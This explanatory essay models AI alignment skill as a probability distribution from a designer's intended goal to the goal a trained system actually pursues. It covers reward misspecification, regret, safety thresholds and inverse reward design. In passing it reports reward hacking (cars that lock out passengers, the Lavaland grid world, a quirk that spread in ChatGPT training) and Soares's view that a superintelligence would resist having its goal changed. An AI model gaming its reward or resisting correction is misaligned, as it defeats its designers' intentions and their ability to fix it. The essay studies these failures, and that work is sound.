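# Alignment skill as a mapping from intended goals to implemented goals

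## Background: designers, reward functions and regret

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. A designer starts with a goal, writes down an objective to represent it, and trains a system on that objective. The trained system may pursue the intended goal, something close to it, or something else. We can describe a designer's skill as a mapping from intended goals to implemented goals, which gives the probability of each goal the system might end up pursuing for each goal the designer might intend. The practical question is how accurate this mapping must be for the resulting system to be safe. Stating that question precisely requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

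### The Markov decision process

The usual set-up has a designer, an agent and an environment. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the designer has preferences about how events in the environment unfold, produces the agent, and decides whether to deploy it. The agent is the AI system, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a chessboard, a warehouse or a computer network. In *Specification* (Van Roy, 2025), the agent observes the state of the environment at each time step and applies an action. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance.

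The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Take a robot that has to carry a parcel across a courtyard to an office. Its MDP has these parts:

- A set of states, S: the depot, a flower bed, two stretches of paved path, three stretches of service road, the office, and an idle state after delivery.
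- A set of actions, A: which way to drive next, or to wait.
- Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a): the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Every move in the courtyard succeeds, so each of these is 0 or 1.
- A start state, s₀: the depot.
- A reward function, r, which gives a number for every state the agent moves into. Say 10 for the office, −5 for each step in the flower bed, and 0 for everything else.
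- A discount factor, γ (gamma), at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Here γ = 0.9.

Real agents rarely observe the whole state. A robot's camera, for example, cannot see around corners. Marklund and colleagues first state their definitions for an agent that sees everything, then extend them to agents that see only part of the state.

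### Policy, value and regret

A policy, π, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Three policies matter in the courtyard. Before reaching the office, the agent can take one step through the flower bed, two steps along the path, or three steps along the road.

The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the reward it collects:

V(π; r) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

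E is the average over any randomness. The r after the semicolon specifies the reward function, because the same behaviour has different values under different reward functions. Much confusion about alignment comes from losing track of which one is being used. For the path, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The road takes one step longer, so its value is 7.29. The flower bed is quickest, but its value is only −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.

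Now write r* for the reward function that would express what the designer wants, and suppose that the numbers above are r*. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent actually follows, both judged by r*:

Regret(π) = max V(π′; r*) − V(π; r*), where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

A robot that drives through the flowers has a regret of 8.1 − 4 = 4.1. One that takes the road has a regret of 0.81, and one that takes the path has a regret of zero.

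Regret, the standard performance measure in reinforcement learning theory, is how far an outcome falls short of the best one. Low regret is therefore good, but high regret can mean either a disappointing result or a harmful one, an objection that Marklund and colleagues raise against much of the earlier theory. A robot that never leaves the depot has a regret of 8.1 but has harmed nothing. In another task, where the best achievable value is 2, the same regret means a value of −6.1, which is real damage.

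### Intended, written and implemented goals

The designer never hands r* to the agent. What the designer supplies is a written objective, r̃, which may be a formula, a specification or a training signal. And what the trained system goes on to pursue is the implemented goal, r̂, meaning the reward function that best describes its behaviour. Suppose the courtyard's designer writes down 10 for reaching the office and forgets about the flowers:

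| Route | Value judged by r* | Regret | Value judged by r̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Service road | 7.29 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Flower bed | 4 | 4.1 | 9 |

A robot that maximises r̃ drives through the flower bed. There is nothing wrong with its learning or its driving.

The implemented goal can also differ from the written one. Suppose the office had a green door throughout training, and the robot learned to head for green doors. In the training courtyard, nobody could tell this apart from heading for the office. Then the caretaker puts up a shed with a green door beside the depot, and the robot starts taking parcels there. Neither the written objective nor r* rewards this.

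Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw nearly the same distinctions under the names ideal, design and revealed specification. Their revealed specification is the observed behaviour itself, whereas r̂ is a goal inferred from it. They also give a good example of r* and r̃ differing with no computer involved. A captive dolphin in Mississippi earned fish for bringing trash to its handler. It began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces to exchange for one fish each. The handler presumably wanted a clean pool, but had in effect offered a fish for each delivery.

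Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, is the classic example of r̃ and r̂ differing. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, wanted correct answers and rewarded Hans for tapping them out with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to tiny unconscious movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He had learned something like "stop tapping when the questioner relaxes", which worked as well as arithmetic as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* (Schmidjell, Range and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Pfungst's finding has made researchers wary of animal experiments ever since.

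Both gaps can occur in one system, so that r̂ differs from r* for two separate reasons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an example. The company had trained its ChatGPT models to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to write playfully. The gap between r* and r̃ arose because the reward signal for that style favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. There was also a gap between r̃ and r̂. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Yet as mentions of creatures became more common under that setting during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where nothing had directly rewarded them. Whether a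 verbal tic counts as a "goal" is debatable, but r̂ only describes what a system does, so for these models it has to include the tic.

For some tasks, a designer can write a reward function that fully captures the intended goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all others expresses everything the player wants. Most tasks are not like that, and carelessness is only a small part of the reason. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing rewards to drafting contracts. A complete contract would settle what happens in every possible state of the world, and economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that people can hardly ever write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it doesn't cover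 what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward designers face the same obstacles. They cannot think of every contingency, the ones they do think of take effort to work out, and they do not know how to turn some of what they care about into a signal that a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

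They also point out where the comparison seems to fail. A human contractor has their own interests, whereas an AI agent has only the goal its designer gives it. But the agent gets the goal as stated, so a conflict of interest still arises wherever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. Courts and custom also help fill in the terms missing from a contract, but a reward function has no such support unless somebody builds in a substitute.

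### Why a goal is modelled as a reward function

It may seem odd to treat everything a designer wants as a table of numbers. The warrant for doing so is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004: whatever we mean by goals and purposes, we can think of it as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start from preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

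- Completeness: of any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects, in equal measure, with the same third one never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same experience before two different histories can change the preference between them only by shrinking its strength by a fixed factor, which is the source of the discount. The theorem also covers the case that matters for alignment, in which the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the learning.

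Many ordinary goals break these rules. "Maximise deliveries, but keep the expected number of accidents below a limit" can violate independence, because mixing a forbidden plan with a very safe option may bring it back under the limit and so reverse a preference. Completeness is also doubtful. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a reward function can encode only goals that rule out incomparable outcomes, and it is far from clear that people can always rank, say, a gain in justice against a loss of mercy. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate a result that Abel and other colleagues proved in 2021, that in any finite environment there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward of this simple kind can reproduce. For example, suppose a robot has two possible actions in each of two rooms, and the designer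 will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two rooms. Such a reward cannot express this goal, because the reward for an action in one room cannot depend on what the robot would do in the other.

Marklund and colleagues assume that r* exists before anyone has written it down, in the sense that the designer could specify their own preferences given enough time. With hardly any time, the designer does not know which specification is right, which Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty. This lets them treat r* as a definite but unknown function, with probabilities over what it might be. The assumption is generous, because a company or a public may have no single coherent set of preferences.

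r* is an idealisation, which weakens safety guarantees more than it weakens evidence of failure. If alignment can fail badly even for a designer whose wishes fit neatly into a reward function, designers whose wishes fit less neatly have no reason to feel safer. But a safety guarantee proved for r* applies to a real designer only as far as r* captures what that designer cares about.

### When different rewards express the same goal

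A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences, which can differ in form and still mean the same thing, and they take the meaning of a reward to be the preferences it expresses. Multiplying every reward in the courtyard by 3 makes the path worth 24.3, the road 21.87 and the flower bed 12, but doesn't change their ranking.

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward for a move from s to s′ by

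r′(s, s′) = r(s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 2 at the depot, 4 on the second stretch of path, and 0 elsewhere. The robot on the path used to collect 0, 0 and 10. Now it collects −2, then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, then 10 − 4 = 6, which looks like a different task. The discounted total is −2 + 3.24 + 4.86 = 6.1, which is 2 less than before. The road and the flower bed also lose 2. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over a long enough run the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving only the potential of the start state, which no policy can affect.

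Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifting reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping its average reward fixed. "The same goal" can therefore mean the same ranking of policies. This makes the raw numerical gap between two reward functions a poor guide to how different the goals are, and better measures of distance exist. Regret also has no natural unit, because tripling r* triples every regret, so a statement such as "regret below 5" is meaningful only after someone fixes the scale of r*.

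Agreeing on the best policy is a weaker condition than agreeing on the ranking of policies. If the designer remembers the flowers but sets the penalty at −1 instead of −5, the route through the flower bed is worth 8, less than the path's 8.1 but more than the road's 7.29. The robot still takes the path, but if the path is closed for repairs, it drives over the flowers even though the designer would have wanted it to take the road.

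The ranking also depends on the environment. If a fence surrounds the flower bed, the objective that ignores flowers ranks every policy that is still possible just as r* does. A designer who tests the robot in the fenced courtyard will find no fault in the objective, but the fault will appear once the fence is removed.

A system has the designer's goal in full if its r̂ ranks policies as r* does in every environment it will meet, even if the two functions assign different numbers. A weaker match may also be enough, as with the robot that undervalues flowers but still takes the path. But a designer who intends r* cannot be sure which r̂ will result. The alignment skill K(r̂ | r*) gives the probability of each possible r̂. How good does this skill have to be, and in which respects, for the resulting system to be safe?

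## Alignment skill as a conditional probability distribution

Alignment skill, K(r̂ | r*), is a conditional probability distribution over implemented goals r̂ given an intended goal r*. For each intended goal, the probabilities of all possible implemented goals add up to 1. K(r* | r*) is the probability of getting a system that ranks policies as the designer does.

Take two designers who each want a robot for the courtyard. The careful designer wants quick deliveries and undamaged flowers. The hurried designer wants only quick deliveries, because builders will dig up the flower bed next week anyway. Suppose their skill looks like this:

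| | Robot spares the flowers | Robot takes the shortest route | Robot heads for green doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful designer | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Hurried designer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

"Alignment skill" is not a standard term, but several frameworks contain parts of the idea. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a human has a utility function over many attributes of the world, and a robot has a proxy that covers only some of them. The utility function is a single r* and the proxy a single r̂, with no probabilities. Turner (2021), in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, counts how many variants of a reward function would make it optimal to seek power. In a reply to a reader, Turner adds that he makes no claim about which variants people are likely to specify. K weights each goal by how likely a designer is to end up with it, which neither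 of these frameworks does.

### Perfect skill and no skill

A designer with perfect skill has K(r* | r*) = 1 for every r*. A designer with no skill has K(r̂ | r*) = Q(r̂), where Q is the same distribution whatever the designer wants, so all the rows in the table would be identical.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give simple decision rules that fit these extremes. In their version of the video game Pac-Man, the game can end with a cherry, an apple or death by ghost. One rule picks each ending with equal probability, and another always picks the ghost. Both ignore the utility function that the designer supplies, so both represent no skill. A rule that always picks the ending with the highest utility represents perfect skill, if the designer supplied the right utilities. The rule that always picks the ghost would satisfy a designer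 who wanted Pac-Man to die, but only by luck, so skill has to be judged across a range of intended goals.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a reward function "uninformed" if it carries no information about r* or the environment. Their example is a neural network that was meant to learn a reward from human feedback but still has its random initial weights. An agent that maximised the network's output would pursue an arbitrary goal, and they expect the result to be catastrophic if the agent were superintelligent.

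Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises −r* will typically achieve far less value than one with an uninformed reward function. Yet −r* depends perfectly on r*, and a flipped sign in the code could be enough to produce it. Mutual information measures only the strength of this dependence, and safety also requires the probability to fall on the right goals.

### The two stages

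Between r* and r̂ comes the written objective, r̃. Let S(r̃ | r*) be the probability that a designer who intends r* writes down r̃, and T(r̂ | r̃) the probability that training on r̃ produces a system that pursues r̂. Then

K(r̂ | r*) = Σ T(r̂ | r̃) S(r̃ | r*), where the sum runs over all written objectives r̃.

The courtyard table comes from this formula. Suppose the careful designer remembers to write a penalty for crushing flowers with probability 0.8 and forgets it with probability 0.2. The hurried designer never writes one. Training with the penalty gives a robot that spares the flowers with probability 0.9 and one that heads for green doors with probability 0.1. Training without it gives the shortest route with probability 0.8, green doors with 0.1, and a robot that spares the flowers anyway with 0.1, perhaps because earlier training left it with a habit of steering round plants. The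 careful designer's chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The last 0.02 is the chance that the designer forgets the penalty and the robot's habit makes up for it. Because of the same habit, the hurried designer gets the wrong robot one time in ten.

If training ignores the written objective, T(r̂ | r̃) is just T(r̂), and the formula reduces to K(r̂ | r*) = T(r̂). There is then no alignment skill, however well the designer writes the objective. The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks that most of the alignment problem lies near this extreme. He thinks pointing a powerful mind at anything at all is harder than choosing what to point it at. One of his test cases is a machine that only maximises the amount of diamond in the world, a goal that can be written down without settling any question of human values. The challenge is to build a mind that cleanly pursues that goal, and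 Soares does not count a training scheme that makes an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts as a solution. If he is right, improving S will do little good until T improves.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a system trained on r̃ need not pursue r̃. Many discussions of reward design implicitly assume that it does, and so that T is perfect. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines led it to recognise, seek and put away trash, but the robot need not come to value the reward or anything that the reward function describes. r̃ and r̂ may even be different kinds of object, since r̃ can be a file of human judgements, while r̂ is a description of what a system does.

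The formula assumes that r* affects r̂ only through r̃. Marklund and colleagues make the corresponding assumption in their model, where the designer encodes r* in a message and the agent builds its reward function from the message alone. This assumption seems to fail when a designer watches a robot crush the flowers and then retrains it, because the designer's knowledge of r* enters a second time. We can fix this by letting r̃ stand for everything the designer supplies over the whole project, including corrections. Text that a language model is trained on before anyone specifies a particular task belongs to T because it is the same for every r*, even though it contains a lot about what people generally want.

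### Whose probabilities these are

A finished system has whatever goal it has, so the probabilities must express somebody's uncertainty. For Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, it is the designer's. In one of their examples, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, and an AI with bias b prefers the action θ + b. They represent a training procedure by a probability distribution over b, which expresses what the designer believes about the AI's bias after using that procedure. This is one row of K, for the simple case in which a single number describes the whole error in the goal. If the AI may act freely, the designer's expected loss is the average of b², which splits into two parts:

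expected loss = (average bias)² + variance of the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues call low variance "interpretability" because behavioural tests and studies of a network's internals narrow the designer's beliefs about b. Such work tells the designer more about a system without changing its goal, whereas K describes what to expect before training starts. Tests on the finished system can improve safety if the designer discards the systems that fail. The goals of deployed systems then follow a different distribution from the goals of trained ones.

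The designer's beliefs may also be mistaken. A company and an outside auditor can assign different probabilities to the outcomes of the same procedure, and overconfidence does not make a company more skilled. We can also read K as how often each r̂ would result if the designer repeated the project many times, with fresh random starting weights and fresh opportunities for human error. A safety claim is reliable only to the extent that the stated beliefs match these frequencies.

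On either reading, K holds the method, the training environment and the budget fixed. A budget that paid for training in twenty courtyards with doors of different colours would give the designer a different K, in which the green-door robot is less likely. So no single number measures how good a company is at alignment. K does not hold the future environment fixed. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that, for a given r*, r̂ is independent of the environment in which the agent will act. The green-door robot fits this assumption, because the training courtyard shaped its goal and the caretaker's new shed did not. The assumption fails if the designer learns about the shed in advance and changes the reward.

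### The safety condition

For each intended goal r*, the catastrophic set C(r*) contains the implemented goals whose pursuit would reduce value, as judged by r*, below a catastrophe threshold, which is left unspecified here. The set varies with the intended goal. For example, destroying every document the system finds would be disastrous if the system was built for an archive, but useful if it was built for a shredding company. The set also depends on where the system operates and how capable it is.

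Let K(C(r*) | r*) be the total probability that K puts on the catastrophic set, and let P(r*) be how common each intended goal is among designers. The safety condition is

Σ P(r*) K(C(r*) | r*) ≤ δ, where the sum runs over all intended goals r*.

In words, the probability of a catastrophic goal, averaged over designers' goals, must be at most δ. The essay *what is it to solve the alignment problem* mentions an informal limit of this kind, which would accept any "less-than-50% chance of killing everyone", though its author wants a fuller kind of success.

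The average probability of catastrophe can be low even if the method always fails for some designers. If one designer in a thousand has a goal that leads to catastrophe every time, and the other designers' goals never do, the average is only 0.001. A stricter condition would require K(C(r*) | r*) ≤ δ for every r*.

The condition also applies to only one system at a time. With δ = 0.01 and a hundred systems with independent errors, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping it near 1% would require a δ of about 0.0001. Real systems often share a base model and a training method, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all hundred share every flaw, the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1%, but any failure affects all of them.

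### Why accuracy is a poor summary

Accuracy, the probability K(r* | r*) of implementing the intended goal, can be a misleading summary of alignment skill, as the following comparison shows. Deploying no system has value 0.

| | Designer A | Designer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the intended goal | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Value if the system has the intended goal | 1 | 1 |
| Value if it has another goal | 0.8 | −100 |
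| Expected value | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Probability of a catastrophic goal | 0 | 0.01 |

Designer A misses the intended goal ten times as often as Designer B, but each of A's misses produces a goal that is only mildly inferior. B's misses are so disastrous that, on average, the world would be slightly better off if B deployed nothing. B would have to miss less than once in 101 attempts to do more good than harm on average, and less than once in 5,050 to do better than A.

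The model of Bergemann and colleagues gives a starker example. Suppose one procedure always produces a bias of 0.2, while another produces no bias 96% of the time and a bias of 1 the other 4%. Both have an expected loss of 0.04, even though only the second ever hits the goal.

Using expected value as the standard would take account of how bad each miss is, but it would require a number for the disaster, and the verdict can depend on that number. If B's disaster were worth −50, B's expected value would be 0.49. If it were worth −1,000, B's expected value would be −9.01. Few people could defend one value for the disaster against the others. The δ condition only requires a judgement about whether an outcome falls below the threshold.

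Because the condition is simple, it treats a bad catastrophe and a far worse one alike and ignores usefulness. For example, a designer whose robots never leave the depot satisfies it with δ = 0. The condition can therefore rule systems out, but a designer choosing among the acceptable ones still has to compare their expected values.

### The (ε, δ)-aligned objective

A similar condition appears in the work of Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. Their definition has three parts:

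- An alignment verifier, Rₐ, takes a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not.
- A probability distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if a sequence drawn from it gets a 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A reward function is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy whose expected reward comes within ε of the maximum produces a δ-aligned distribution.

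Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars whose reward favours avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and moving smoothly. In their example, all the cars stop one day and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with no passengers to disturb the drive. They earn a nearly perfect reward but are useless. Adding an enormous penalty for every sequence that the verifier rejects would fix almost any reward function, but the researchers note that people usually have only an intuitive idea of Rₐ and cannot write it efficiently as a computer program.

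Their δ is the probability that events go badly under a given policy, whereas the δ for K is the probability of ending up with a catastrophic goal. Their definition also applies only to the written objective. It covers every policy that comes within ε of the maximum of r̃, so it protects against errors in r̃ for any training process that reliably produces such a policy. It does not protect against the green-door robot, which scores badly on r̃ once the shed is there.

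Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves reject this definition as too broad. Suppose millions of robotic cars work exactly as designed, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. The reward function fails the test, yet any labour-saving technology could have had the same effect. They prefer a narrower definition, under which a system that learns in a simulator is judged only by what happens in the simulator. K is based on the broad definition. If the designer's r* gives weight to social peace and r̃ does not, the omission is a specification error, and the harm is included in K whether or not AI is to blame. K is therefore less useful than the narrower definition for assigning responsibility, but more useful for assessing danger.

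They also prove how many samples are enough to establish a δ. If the true rate of bad sequences is above δ, the chance that m independent samples all look fine is at most e^(−δm). A person who examines log(1/ν)/δ samples and finds no fault can therefore rule out a rate above δ, with an error probability of at most ν. For δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, that means 300 samples. The proof assumes that the person can recognise a bad sequence, which may not be true. One of their examples is a chatbot meant to make people happy that does so by slowly making them less intelligent.

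Applying the same calculation to K shows why alignment skill is hard to measure. Each sample from K is a whole project, from writing the objective to training the system, whereas a sample of a policy's behaviour takes only one run of a simulator. To show by this method that at most 1% of projects end in a catastrophic goal, developers would need 300 separate projects without a failure. For a δ of one in a million, they would need about 3 million. Developers of the largest systems cannot run that many projects, so they have to infer the probability from theory, from cheaper systems, or from tests on the one system they have.

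### Systems without a single goal

This assumes that a finished system has a goal for r̂ to describe. Soares expects the first human-made minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no distinct goal inside, and their eventual behaviour to depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. For such a system, r̂ might describe it poorly or change over time.

Bergemann and colleagues offer a partial answer. On one reading of their theory, an AI's "preferences" are just shorthand for coherent behaviour, and they expect future systems to be more coherent because of the pressure to make them economically valuable. Soares also expects a full superintelligence to act as if it had one goal, although he thinks that by then it would no longer let anyone change that goal. Neither point helps with a system that is incoherent now.

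We can instead define K over policies, which doesn't require the system to have a goal. K(π | r*) is then the probability that a designer who intends r* ends up with a system that follows policy π, and the safety condition limits the probability of policies whose value V(π; r*) is below the threshold. Turner and Tadepalli describe training in nearly this way, as a process that takes a parameter setting, such as a reward function, and outputs a probability distribution over policies. This version also fits definitions of alignment in terms of behaviour. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) aims for agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, regardless of their internal workings.

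Describing a robot by its policy instead of its goal mainly makes its behavior harder to predict. A policy covers every situation, but a designer can observe only part of it, such as what the robot does while a fence surrounds the flower bed. With a hypothesis about the robot's goal, the designer can predict what it will do when the fence is removed, or when someone adds an arm that allows actions the old policy did not include.

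K over policies also does not distinguish a wrong goal from clumsy pursuit of the right one. One robot may drive into a flower bed because its wheels slip, and another because the shortest route runs through it. If both drive into the flowers equally often, their policies may have the same value. Better motor control would keep the first robot out of the flowers, but it would only help the second drive through them more efficiently.

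## From the intended goal to the written objective

The careful designer's 0.2 chance of forgetting the flower penalty at the writing stage, S(r̃ | r*), was a made-up number. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model of designers from which such probabilities can be calculated. Designers usually try out an objective, watch what the robot does, and adjust the numbers in the objective until the behaviour looks right, so they tend to write objectives that work well in the environment where they tested them.

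### A formula for the designer's mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] ), where ξ follows π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

The symbols mean the following:

- ξ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states the robot passes through.
- φ(ξ) is a list of the trajectory's features, such as the number of steps in the flower bed.
- w* holds the weights that the intended goal puts on those features, so w*·φ(ξ) is the reward judged by r*.
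- w̃ holds the weights the designer writes down, so it represents r̃.
- M̃ is the design environment, in which the designer tries the objective out.
- π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is how likely the designer expects the robot to be to follow ξ in M̃ when it has the objective w̃.
- E is the average over those trajectories. The whole expectation is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃.
- β (beta) is how reliably the designer picks better objectives over worse ones.

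The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over every objective the designer could have written makes the probabilities add up to 1.

We can read β as the designer's skill at this stage. When β = 0, the designer picks an objective at random, and when β is large, the designer almost always picks one of the best. Each extra unit of regret in the design environment divides an objective's probability by e^β. Like regret, β has no natural unit, because tripling r* has the same effect as tripling β.

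Suppose the careful designer tests in the open courtyard and considers three objectives. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the robot always takes the best route for its objective.

| Written objective | Robot's route | True value | Probability at β = 0.2 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, avoid flowers | Paved path | 8.1 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Deliver, avoid flowers and path | Service road | 7.29 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
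| Deliver | Flower bed | 4 | 0.19 | 0.0002 |

The skilled designer still overdoes the penalties one time in six, which costs little, but hardly ever forgets the flowers.

If a fence surrounds the flower bed during testing, the robot takes the path whether or not the objective mentions flowers, so the first and third objectives look equally good. The probability of forgetting the flowers is then 0.35 at β = 0.2 and 0.45 at β = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as β grows. More skill makes this mistake more likely because it only helps the designer avoid the objective whose fault shows up in the test. Serious errors are rare in the situations the designer tested, but the formula doesn't limit how serious a likely error can be in other situations. A designer with a very high β can therefore still write an objective that leads to catastrophe once the fence is removed.

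### Working back to the intended goal

An agent that knows this about designers need not take r̃ literally. It can treat the written objective as evidence about r* and work backwards:

1. Start with a prior, P(w), which says how plausible each possible intended goal is before the designer writes anything.
2. Work out how the written objective would make a robot behave in the design environment.
3. For each possible goal w, calculate how likely a designer with that goal would have been to write w̃. This means scoring the behaviour by w and comparing it with what every other available objective would have achieved.
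4. Multiply by the prior and rescale, which gives the posterior, P(w | w̃, M̃).

The comparison in step 3 resembles how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". The comparison is also the computationally demanding step, because each alternative objective requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternatives, and the other infers the goal as if the agent had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour from step 2. β is larger when the agent assumes a more skilled designer.

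Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 chance that its designer cares about flowers, and the designer has written "deliver". If the designer tested in the fenced courtyard, they would be equally likely to write this whether or not they cared, so the agent's belief stays at 0.1. If the designer tested in the open courtyard and β is 2, the probability of writing "deliver" is 0.0002 for a designer who cares and 0.83 for one who doesn't, so the agent's belief drops to about 1 in 33,000. The agent's conclusion depends on where the designer tested, so an agent that is wrong about M̃ can be confidently wrong about r*.

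The agent then has to act on its uncertainty. Maximising the average reward is not enough. With a 0.1 chance that flowers matter, the flower bed has an average value of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5, which beats the path's 8.1, so the robot drives over the flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the agent draw a sample of goals from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

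ξ* = argmax over ξ of ( min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ).

The flower bed's worst case is 4 and the path's is 8.1, so the robot takes the path. In their trials, picking the worst goal separately at each time step was more robust than picking one for the whole trajectory. They suspected this was because the method then didn't need a single sampled goal that gave every terrain a low value.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the features of one action happen to be coded as zeros, that action scores zero under every goal, and the agent picks it unless the alternative is better under all of them. One remedy is to fix the value of the starting state at zero, which tends to make a very uncertain agent stay where it is.

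This changes what the system does with r̃ but doesn't make the designer better at writing objectives, so in the two-stage formula it improves T and leaves S unchanged.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. Alice, the simulated designer, forgets that lava might exist. Her design map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps contain 5% lava. The baseline was a robot that maximised Alice's objective literally, and the researchers measured how often each robot entered lava. There were four conditions:

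| Condition | What the robot senses | What goes wrong on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Alice's objective has no meaningful weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree throughout the design map | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square and no lava indicator | Alice fitted her objective to samples of grass, dirt and target, so it gives lava an arbitrary value |
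| Classifier | The output of a classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as target |

In the first two conditions, the robot that inferred Alice's goal and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than the literal robot. It did about as well with raw observations, although nobody had given it a concept of lava. Goals that penalised lava fitted Alice's objective as well as goals that didn't, so planning for the worst case kept the robot away. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, because there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava square "target", and the robot had to use the classifier's labels when inferring Alice's goal.

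These results show that the inversion can work when an agent knows the design environment. They provide little evidence about real designers, since no people took part and the researchers drew the objectives in the first two conditions at random. The method also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The robot can also recover only goals that its prior includes. If it saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants.

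### Better questions and smaller problems

Other researchers have tried to improve S itself by changing what the designer has to write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces one large design problem with a series of small questions. In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But she has not penalised overnight flights, and the next time the assistant buys one.

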